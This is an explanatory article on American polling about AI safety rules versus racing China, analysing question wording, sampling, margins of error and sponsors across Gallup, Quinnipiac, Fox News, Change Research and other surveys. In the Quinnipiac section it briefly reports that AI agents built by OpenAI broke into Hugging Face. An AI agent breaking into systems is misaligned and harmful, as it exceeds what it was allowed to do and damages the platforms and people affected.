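# American Public Opinion on AI Safety Rules and Competition with China

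## What these polls ask, and the argument they test

Since at least 2024, pollsters have asked American voters whether the government should impose safety rules on artificial intelligence (AI) even if the rules slow US companies down or help China catch up. Safety rules here are legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, such as a duty to test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In most of the polls, more people choose rules than speed. The size of that lead varies a good deal with the wording of the question, and with some wordings more people choose speed.

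State legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by December 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That month, the president signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them (preemption).

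### The race argument

Proponents of light regulation argue that the United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI, and that the winner will gain national security and economic power. They say that rules take companies time and money to follow, and that fifty different sets of state rules take more than one. Because Chinese companies do not face those rules, the argument goes, each new burden on American firms shrinks the American lead. The White House's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that to win, the firms must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls this the main argument against regulation.

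Few proponents ask for no rules at all. The executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and exempts state child-safety laws from its proposed preemption. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by the AI industry, told CNBC that it wants a consistent national framework. A poll that asks people to choose between safety rules and no rules therefore measures support for a position that the argument's main backers say they do not hold.

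*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law professor's critique, identifies three premises in the argument: that a lead won by moving faster will last, that rules slow companies down appreciably, and that the lead adds more to national security than the lack of oversight takes away. Abiri disputes all three, noting for instance that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Polls can't settle these disputes, but they can show whether voters would accept safety rules even if the rules did slow companies down, and whether hearing about China changes voters' minds.

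Both matter to people who want to win votes in Congress. Leading the Future began with $100 million and a promise to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported. The head of its advocacy arm claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach in CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). On the other side, a co-founder of Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the political risk now lies in ignoring public demand for safeguards. If voters back away from rules once China comes up, the race argument is worth advertising; otherwise, legislators can vote for rules with less fear. America's New Majority Project, a polling project, attached a note on "how to use this data"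 to one of its surveys, advising readers that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions.

### Forms of question

The simplest way to test the argument is to ask about one proposal and include a drawback: "Should companies have to test powerful AI systems before release, even if testing delays new products by a year?" The answers show whether people still support testing despite the delay, but the pollster must also ask the question without the delay to measure how much support it removes. The difference can be large. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". Many AI polls describe the drawback more vaguely, and "more slowly" may mean a week to one respondent and a decade to another.

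In a forced-choice question, the pollster asks people to choose between competing positions: "Which is closer to your view: the government should set safety rules for AI, or the government should let companies move as fast as they can?" People have to weigh the positions against each other, and the results show which one more of them choose. The question doesn't measure how strongly they hold that view, and someone who wants a few light rules has to pick a side that fits badly.

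Other polls have respondents rate the importance of each goal separately, with questions such as "How important is it that the United States stays ahead of China in AI: extremely, very, somewhat, or not important?" Because respondents can give every goal the top rating, their answers don't show which goal they would give up if two conflicted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called human control of AI, protection of workers and technological innovation extremely or very important.

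It is even easier to express support in response to an agree/disagree item, such as "Do you agree or disagree that Congress should regulate AI more strictly?", which mentions neither a drawback nor an opposing position. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" and found broad support. Because that item alone couldn't show which kinds of regulation people preferred, the researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge packages of policy features that vary at random.

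A before-and-after design comes closest to imitating a campaign. The pollster asks, "Should the government limit how fast companies develop AI?", describes China's progress, and asks again. Because the same people answer twice, differences between samples can't explain a change in the results. But the change is the effect of one text read minutes earlier, usually with no reply from the other side, and some respondents may guess the pollster's aim. The design also doesn't show whether the change would last a week or survive an opponent's advertisement.

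All the questions that mention a downside to safety rules assume that rules slow AI down, and not everyone will accept that premise. A person who picks safety may think the delay is worth it or may not believe there would be a delay, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

### Wording, options and order

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it by writing 53 questions in two opposite versions and randomly assigning respondents to one or the other. On 52 of the 53, more people appeared to hold the belief when the question expressed it as a statement to agree with. In one example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result of an election they narrowly lose, but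 only 52% disagreed with the statement that candidates need not accept it. If the bias is equally strong in both versions, the true figure is the midpoint, 66%, and the agreeable wording added 14 points. Most of these questions concerned rumors and political facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI policy. The direction probably does, so 80% agreement with a safety statement probably overstates support in a way that a forced-choice result does not.

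In a forced-choice question, support for a position depends on the alternative offered. In the June 2026 survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a ban on local data centers drew 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails, though the ban was worded identically both times. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank wary of heavy technology regulation, attacks a Blue Rose Research poll on AI for the alternatives it offered. The poll asked people to choose between help for workers that limits tech profits and incentives for tech companies that eliminate jobs. ITIF objects that this pairing assumes a conflict that may not exist. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a question that assumes a conflict between safety and beating China.

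Smaller changes in wording matter too. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 77% of adults said AI companies should stop or slow down, and CBS News and YouGov found 55%. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares these two polls with three others. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which give a reason and an end point. The CBS options had neither. The two polls used different samples, so the gap does not measure the effect of those words alone. A split-ballot experiment would measure it by giving randomly chosen halves of one sample different wordings, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

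Offering "not sure" as an answer lowers the share of people who choose each of the others. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered it in a question on whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI, a third of adults chose it. Without that option, many of them would have guessed, and their guesses would have been counted as opinions. The same public views can therefore produce a majority in a poll without "not sure" and only a plurality in a poll with it.

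Earlier questions affect answers to later ones. Pew's guide reports that 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the country's direction when asked right after a question about President George W. Bush, compared with 78% when that question didn't come first. Asking about AI-made bioweapons just before a tradeoff question will probably increase the share who choose safety, and asking about the Chinese military will probably reduce it. The order of the answers can also matter, so Pew Research Center (2026) rotated "the U.S. is more advanced" and "China is more advanced" in its questionnaire.

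A double-barrelled question combines two issues, such as "Should the government require safety tests for AI and keep advanced chips out of China?" Someone who supports only one of these policies cannot answer accurately, and a yes may reflect support for just one of them.

### Who answers

A probability panel is a standing pool of people whom a polling organization recruits by random selection from the population. AP-NORC uses one called AmeriSpeak. For a December 2025 Fox News poll, the pollsters instead drew names at random from a national voter file, then interviewed people by phone or texted them a link to the survey. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who answer surveys online, and the pollster weights their responses so that the sample resembles the population. The AI Policy Institute bought its sample from opt-in panels and weighted it by gender, race and ethnicity, education,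 age and 2024 presidential vote.

Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster weights on. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which would matter especially in a poll about AI. The AI Policy Institute answers that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got closely matching results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's respondents also came from online volunteers, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to both.

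Polls also differ in the population they describe. Polls of adults include people who cannot or do not vote. Registered voters are closer to the electorate, and likely voters are in principle closer still, but the pollster has to predict who will turn out, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that this prediction can introduce error. Voters are the natural group for judging what a legislator risks at the next election, and adults are the natural group for judging what the country wants.

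### Margin of error and weighting

If a poll were repeated 100 times, its figure should fall within the margin of error of the true one in 95 of them, counting only the error from random sampling. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Pollsters usually quote it for p = 0.5, where it is largest. For 1,007 people, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about 3.1 points.

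The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 people and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. Weighting makes the margin larger than it would be for a simple random sample of that size. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each one counts for more than one person, so the result depends on fewer people than the total surveyed. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin. The same calculation works for the five polls that Hendrix compared.

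| Poll (2026) | Population | People | Textbook margin | Reported margin | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October | Registered voters | 1,381 | 2.6 | 3.4 | about 830 |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | about 1,140 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Adults | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.5 | about 780 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Adults | 2,051 | 2.2 | 2.5 | about 1,540 |
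| AI Policy Institute, June | Likely voters | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 540 |
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | 1,005 | 3.1 | 3 | no reduction |

Fox's margin of error matches the textbook formula, apparently with no allowance for weighting. Its poll was therefore not necessarily more precise than the AI Policy Institute's, and the printed margins are not a reliable way to rank the two. The formula also assumes random selection, so the margin for an opt-in sample is a convention. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* lists opt-in polls among those that may carry no margin.

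A lead has a larger margin of error than a single percentage, because a sample that overstates support for one side usually understates support for the other. If a poll with an effective sample of 540 finds safety ahead of speed by 50% to 40%, the margin of error on that ten-point lead is about 8 points, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

Party figures are even less precise. The AI Policy Institute's sample included about 339 Republicans, which gives a textbook margin of error of 5.3 points. If weighting reduces precision as much for this subgroup as for the whole sample, the margin grows to about 7.2 points, and a reported 60% of Republicans could be anything from 53% to 67%. If the Democratic group is of similar size, the margin on the difference between the parties is √(7.2² + 7.2²), or roughly 10 points. A gap of five or six points between Republicans and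 Democrats in one such poll may therefore be due to chance, but a gap in the same direction across several polls is better evidence of a real difference.

The margin of error doesn't account for bad wording, volunteers who differ from everyone else, or people who never answer surveys. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's director of survey research, called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). Election polls give some idea of how much it leaves out, because they can be checked against the vote. A study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, summarized in Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error*, put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual printed figure. There is no national vote on AI safety rules, so polls about them can't be checked this way.

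## Gallup's question on safety rules at the cost of slower development

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked American adults to choose between two government approaches to AI. The government could "maintain" rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or it could develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that meant "reducing" those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose rules, compared with 79% of Republicans and independents.

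Gallup drew the sample from the Gallup Panel, a probability panel. The 71-point lead is far larger than its margin of error, which would be about 5 points even with an effective sample of 500 people.

In the same survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. These shares add up to 159%, so at least 59% of adults must have given both answers. Some of them may accept a smaller lead in exchange for safety, and others may doubt that slower development would make America lose its lead.

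Vigers and Lall report that 97% of adults said AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Since 9% chose speed and only about 3% did not want rules, roughly two-thirds or more of the people who chose speed still wanted some rules. Their position is close to that of the White House and Leading the Future, which favor light rules.

Adults agreed less about who should write the rules. The US government was chosen by 54%, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16% would let each company make its own. At least 26% of adults wanted the government to maintain safety rules but didn't choose it to create them. Some may have thought that suitable rules already existed, and others may have wanted the industry to write rules for the government to uphold. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. For a legislator considering a new federal law,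 the 54% figure for creating rules is probably a better guide than the 80% figure for maintaining them.

### The sponsor

Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded in 2021. Schmidt had previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the request of Congress. In *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), SCSP says its purpose is to make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. Its first board included two former senior Pentagon officials, a former deputy national security adviser and a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP's short profile, *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, calls 2025 to 2030 the "critical window" in a competition SCSP wants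 America to win, and warns of intensifying rivalry with China and Russia.

A sponsor can influence a poll through the questions it chooses, their order and the results it publicizes. If a group campaigning for AI safety had published the 80% figure, readers would have reason to suspect it of choosing a favorable wording. SCSP, an organization devoted to technological competition, had no such obvious motive, because a finding that Americans wanted to develop AI as fast as possible would have suited it at least as well.

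This makes the result only somewhat more credible. An organization can want the United States to beat China and also want safety rules, and former defense officials have their own reasons to care about secure data and reliable systems. A result that goes against the race argument therefore doesn't clearly go against SCSP's interests. The question's wording could also be slanted even if the sponsor acted in good faith.

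### The June 2026 survey

Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults online in June 2026. The summary of findings in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) mainly covers knowledge of AI, trust, training and the economy. It contains no new figure for the choice between safety rules and faster development, so the 80% is best treated as a measure of opinion in 2025.

Other answers give some idea of how opinion may have moved. The share of adults who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%. Trust in AI stayed low and changed little, while optimism about its effect on jobs, productivity and the economy fell. In 2025, 56% of the people who preferred speed trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred rules. If trust and this preference are still related, the small change in trust gives no reason to expect a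 large move toward speed. Lower economic optimism probably makes speed less attractive, since economic gains are one of the main promised benefits of faster development.

A separate series that Gallup runs with Bentley University suggests the same. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Gallup therefore asked its question on rules and speed when Americans were relatively relaxed about AI. Support for rules may well have grown since, though it was already at 80% and had little room to grow.

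### How the wording could affect the answer

Gallup's question gives slower development as the downside of choosing rules and doesn't mention China or any other country overtaking the United States. This probably increases support for rules. Respondents can accept "more slowly" without picturing anyone being worse off. Losing a lead to a rival is a more definite loss, and it is the one predicted by people who make the race argument.

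Polls that do mention falling behind have produced mixed results. Respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

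The word "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, as does "reducing" them in the other option. People often prefer to leave things as they are, particularly on subjects they know little about, so this wording probably increases support for rules too. It also overstated the rules in place in 2025, when the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Someone who chose to maintain rules may have imagined protections that Congress had never passed. After learning this, that person might support a bill creating them, or might decide that the country was managing without them.

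Including "data security" alongside AI safety makes the question double-barrelled. Many people have had a password or card number stolen, but far fewer have encountered a dangerous AI system. Respondents who worry about only one of these problems will still choose rules, while those who choose speed must be willing to weaken both protections. The phrase can therefore only increase support for rules. It may also win over some people who worry about China, if it makes them think of foreign governments collecting Americans' data.

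The speed option is also extreme. A respondent who wanted somewhat lighter rules and somewhat faster progress had to choose between keeping the rules and going "as quickly as possible", and may have chosen the rules because that option was closer to their view.

All four features probably raised support for safety rules, so 80% is likely an overestimate of how many people would choose them in a more neutral question. But the features are unlikely to account for the whole lead. Mentioning casualties in Pew's Iraq question lowered support by 25 points, and casualties are a much more alarming consequence than slower software development. If different wording lowered support for rules by 25 points in Gallup's survey, and all of those people chose speed instead, rules would still lead by 55% to 34%.

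### Quinnipiac's question on independent standards

Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults a similar question between September 24 and 27, 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The university ran the survey with its schools of business and of computing and engineering. For its national polls, live interviewers call randomly dialed landlines and cell phones, according to the method note for a July 2026 survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

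This wording avoids two of the problems in Gallup's. It describes a requirement to place on companies without suggesting that it already exists, and it leaves out data security. Opposition was 9% in both polls. The higher support, 86% against 80%, corresponds to a smaller share of people without an opinion, about 5% compared with 11% in Gallup's survey. The similarity suggests that "maintain" and "data security" did not add very much to the support Gallup found. The comparison is loose because the polls took place a year apart and Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to an interviewer.

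Quinnipiac's question also has weaknesses. Respondents supported or opposed a single proposal, with no rival position to consider, so acquiescence bias may have raised the figure. The word "independent" is also appealing. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, but only 48% wanted the government to do it, so a question about government standards might have drawn less support. The published results begin with questions about threats to human survival and trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the interviewers followed that order, respondents had already spent several minutes thinking about the dangers of AI.

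The poll's timing may also have increased support. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes that attack and other breaches as a source of growing fear. The interviews ended just before President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. Some of the 86% might now think those voluntary assessments are sufficient.

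Slower development was no sacrifice for the 77% of respondents who wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" gave them no reason to object. The race argument has to persuade the other 23%, for whom delay might be a real drawback. Since 86% of all respondents supported the standards, at least 9 percentage points of that support came from this group, which means at least 39% of its members accepted the delay. The true share could be much higher, but the totals alone can't show how much.

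The totals also limit how far the parties could have differed. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, and every opponent of the standards was a Republican, 30% of Republicans would have been opposed. The actual share was probably lower, since some Democrats and independents must have opposed the standards too.

### Fox News's question on the public interest and innovation

Between May 15 and 18, 2026, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation. Among Democrats, 83% chose protection, as did 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans.

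Beacon Research, a Democratic polling firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, directed the survey. The respondents came from a national voter file, as in Fox's December 2025 poll. Of the 1,002 voters, 744 answered by phone and 258 online. Fox gave a margin of error of 3 points.

This question tests the race argument less well than Gallup's or Quinnipiac's, because voters ranked two goals without being told that protecting the public would slow innovation. "Public interest" also covers far more than the safety of powerful AI systems. Some voters may have been thinking of jobs, children using chatbots, or electricity bills. The result shows which goal voters would put first when writing rules, but little about how much innovation they would give up.

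About twice as many people chose innovation in the Fox poll as chose speed in Gallup's, probably because promoting innovation is easier to support than going as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's "unsure" option doesn't explain the difference, since excluding the people who chose it would have made Gallup's result 90% to 10%. Fox also interviewed registered voters, while Gallup surveyed all adults. Quinnipiac's September poll offered a similar choice between safety and innovation, and Claims Journal reports that 81% put safety first, almost exactly the same share as in the Fox poll.

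Age divided voters more than party did. Among voters under 30, 66% prioritized protecting the public, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 22 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was only 6 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size, although Gallup found a 9-point gap in the same direction. Younger voters were also less likely to call AI regulation extremely or very urgent (69% compared with 84%). They are therefore the most likely to be receptive to an argument for speed, but even they favored protecting the public over innovation by a wide margin.

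Like Gallup's respondents, voters in the Fox poll did not clearly favor putting the government in charge. When Fox asked who should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, 54% named the tech industry, 51% the federal government and 39% the states, and voters could name more than one. Gallup's respondents had split just as evenly between having the government in charge and having companies work together. A candidate could therefore share the public's broad support for safeguards while preferring industry standards to a federal law.

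The parties differed much more when Fox asked about other countries. Voters overall split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. Gallup had asked how the country should develop AI, and only 14% of adults and 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work independently. But Gallup's alternatives were partnerships with allies and friendly countries, while "other countries" in the Fox question could include China. Many Republicans may be willing to work with allies on AI but reluctant to make rules with a rival.

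## Polls that name falling behind China as the price

People who chose safety in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls gave up only speed. Change Research, an American polling company, raised the possibility that stricter AI rules might cede the American lead to China when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters between April 3 and 7, 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. Republicans opposed regulation more often than Democrats or independents did, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

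Swartz, the company's head of product, gives neither the exact wording nor any percentages, and Change Research requires registration to see the crosstabs. A "majority" could be 51% or 75%. The statement about Republicans is weaker and would hold even if they split 42% to 40%. Swartz makes a stronger claim about the company's 2025 survey, that it showed majority support in every party. If the difference in phrasing is deliberate, fewer than half of Republicans chose stricter rules in April 2026. The mention of China could explain that, but so could a change in Republican opinion during a year when the White House moved against state AI laws.

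### Change Research's March 2025 survey

Change Research had asked a milder version of the question a year earlier, in a survey of 2,299 registered voters from March 23 to 28, 2025, and that time it published both the wording and the percentages. One option was "strict rules to make AI safe and fair", with slower innovation and a weaker position for American companies in world markets as the stated drawbacks. The other was "fewer rules so the U.S. can innovate quickly and compete globally", with increased AI risks as the stated drawback.

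Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that voters preferred strict rules by 62% to 20%, with 18% not sure. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose strict rules. The summary quotes that option only as far as "even if it slows innovation", omitting that the 62% also accepted less competitive American companies.

The 42-point lead for rules is much smaller than the 71-point lead Gallup found in the same year. Change Research's question described a more serious downside to rules, and its alternative, "fewer rules", was easier to accept than Gallup's "as quickly as possible". Either difference could have reduced the lead, and the two surveys don't show which mattered more.

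The question didn't name China, but the one before it did. In that question, respondents read that the government had policies to slow China's AI development, and the first answer option called protecting America's lead "vital". An earlier section on "abundance" introduced the idea that "we need to make it easier for people to build things" and asked whether there was too much regulation of housing, power plants and medical treatments. Both passages probably pushed some people toward fewer rules. The answer order may have had a slight opposite effect. The questionnaire marks several items for answer rotation but not this one, so strict rules apparently always came first, which may have slightly raised the share of people who chose them.

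Change Research recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and through text messages to numbers on the voter file. As responses came in, it spent more on advertisements aimed at groups with too few respondents. It then weighted the sample by traits including age, education, race and 2024 presidential vote. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points accounts for weighting and implies an effective sample of about 1,980. The AI questions came near the end of a long questionnaire that included many questions about President Trump's conduct, and some of his supporters may have quit before reaching them. Weighting by 2024 vote corrects the share of Trump voters in the sample, but not any differences between the Trump voters who quit and those who continued.

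The company seems to have asked about AI on its own initiative, not for a client. Its questionnaire has a separate section for client questions, which are about the Wikimedia Foundation.

Change Research also reports that 65% of voters in this survey considered preserving the American lead a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. The 65% probably combines people who wanted to continue the policies against China with those who said the goal made sense but the policies weren't working. Since 62% chose strict rules, at least 27% of all voters must have wanted both the rules and the lead. At least 30% of Republicans wanted both.

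### The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, had reported a similar preference in 2024. It polled 1,040 people in late June and gave the results to TIME. The sample was representative by education, gender, race and 2020 party vote. The margin of error was 3.4 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 830 people.

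In one question, 75% each of Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. In another question, 50% wanted the country to use its advantage in AI to impose safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements" that would prevent anyone from building a powerful system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

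TIME presented the results as voters rejecting the claim that regulation would give China the advantage. The questions don't quite test that claim, because neither safety option, as TIME describes it, involves falling behind. The careful approach keeps dangerous tools away from adversaries, so someone could choose it because they worried about China. The option that drew 50% assumes that the United States is ahead and can stop every other country, including China, from building a powerful system. It offered voters both safety and continued superiority, so they had little reason to refuse it. TIME doesn't explain how American testing requirements would restrain a Chinese laboratory.

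In earlier polling by the institute, 82% wanted to slow AI development because of the risk of a catastrophe, and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions differ in several ways, but the gap between that 8% and the 23% here suggests that competition with China is one of the more persuasive reasons a pollster can give for speed.

The same voters also supported protecting the US lead by restricting exports. TIME reports that 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. Support was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 58% favored a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. People who support export bans can want the United States to stay ahead without wanting looser rules at home, but most poll questions that test the race argument don't let them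 express that view.

### Public First's result and other contrary evidence

Public First, a British research consultancy unrelated to the American campaign group Public First Action, found more support for staying ahead in AI than for developing it cautiously. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) reported that 43% of American adults wanted the country to "stay at the technological frontier". Another 35% wanted it to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slower progress and "letting other countries like China take the lead". The remaining 22% didn't know.

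Dupont and colleagues describe the underlying polls as nationally representative but don't report a sample size. An eight-point lead would be outside its margin of error with an effective sample of about 460, and national polls usually have more than that. With an effective sample of 1,000, the margin on the lead would be about 5.5 points. The lead for the frontier was therefore probably real, though modest.

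Every group was divided. Older, wealthier, better educated and more right-wing people were slightly more likely to choose the frontier, but about a third of people in those groups chose responsible development.

Respondents also explained their choices in their own words. Those who chose the frontier mostly cited the danger of letting rivals get ahead. "Don't want China ahead in anything", wrote a Republican man aged 45 to 54. A few didn't mention rivals. One woman hoped for products that would save lives, and another thought that restrictions wouldn't stop the technology from arriving. People on the other side had a wider range of worries, including deepfakes, racial bias and the theft of artists' work. One Republican man in his late fifties or early sixties considered China a threat, but easier to deal with than "the threat of AI amok".

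In the report's foreword, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, argues that the United States must stay at the frontier and complains that the media vilify AI companies. The 43% result suits that view, but many others don't. Only 23% of adults thought trying to create a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, was a good idea, and 64% wanted to make AI companies legally liable for harm from their technology. These results make it less likely that anyone selected the findings to favor the industry.

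The frontier option does not mention removing safety rules. In the same research, 60% of adults said the government should already be requiring companies to disclose details of their models, including their safety testing. The same share agreed that lawmakers should move cautiously to avoid unintended consequences. Many of the people who chose the frontier option may have wanted both to stay ahead and to regulate the companies, so the 43% is better evidence that Americans value the lead than that they want light rules.

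Two years later, a poll of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 did mention weaker safeguards. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, 42% of those who identify with the president's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement prioritized safe AI, and 42% prioritized developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among other Trump voters, 54% prioritized safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster.

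The tie is important because it comes from the president's own base, whose votes matter most to Republican legislators facing a primary. But it isn't a mandate to leave the industry alone, since only 13% of all Trump voters told POLITICO that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted strict rules or broad principles. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, said the results showed that people wanted moderate outcomes. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, similarly told TIME in 2024 that voters wanted neither a halt to AI nor "free rein" for the industry.

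Other pollsters have also found a divided public, as in the September 2026 Politico poll that Goddard described. When America's New Majority Project asked whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid development at home was the greater risk to American safety, a plurality chose Chinese leadership, though only a minority in the same survey favored rapid development.

### The wordings side by side

Some polls about China don't help explain the difference because they measure how much people value U.S. leadership without presenting a tradeoff. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that people value leadership. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, in which more people supported guardrails than thought it important for America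 to lead China in technology. This result is compatible with RAND's finding.

The table below includes only questions that made people choose between positions. It paraphrases each option and separately lists the downside that the pollster attached to it.

| Poll | Safety option | Cost of safety | Speed option | Cost of speed | Safety / speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, May 2024, adults | Develop AI responsibly | Slower progress, and countries like China take the lead | Stay at the frontier with the most powerful systems | None | 35 / 43 |
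| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, voters | Keep dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | None reported | Be the first country with extremely powerful AI | None reported | 75 in each party / not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, voters | Use the US advantage to stop any country building powerful AI | None reported | Outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | None reported | 50 / 23 |
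| Change Research, March 2025, registered voters | Strict rules for safe and fair AI | Slower innovation and less competitive US companies | Fewer rules, to innovate and compete | More AI risk | 62 / 20 |
| Fox News, December 2025, registered voters | Careful approach to manage risks | None reported | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | None reported | 80 / 20 |
| Change Research, April 2026, registered voters | Stricter rules | The US may cede its lead to China | Not published | Not published | Majority for rules |
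| POLITICO, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | Safe and well-regulated AI | China develops faster | Develop AI quickly to beat China | Fewer safeguards | 42 / 42 |

The reversal remains when undecided respondents are excluded. Support for safety would then be 45% in the Public First poll, 68% in the AI Policy Institute's question about outpacing China and 76% in Change Research's 2025 survey.

The polls' dates don't fully explain the difference either. The AI Policy Institute polled within about two months of Public First's report and found safety 27 points ahead. Balara reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. If 7% of adults had switched from the frontier to responsible development since Public First's poll, its result would now be 42% to 36% in favor of responsible development. That would reverse the order, but the 6-point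 gap would still be far smaller than Change Research's 42 points.

The population sampled is also unlikely to explain the difference. Public First surveyed adults and Change Research surveyed registered voters, but Gallup and Quinnipiac also surveyed adults and found some of the largest majorities for safety. Recruiting through social media advertisements, as Change Research did, doesn't explain it either, because Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file and found even more support for caution.

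Fox's two polls suggest that mentioning China does little by itself to persuade voters to favor speed. About 80% chose the careful approach in December 2025, when the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed. Balara reports that about the same share chose the public interest in May 2026, when the question didn't mention China. The questions differed in other ways, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the same firms directed both surveys and used the same methods.

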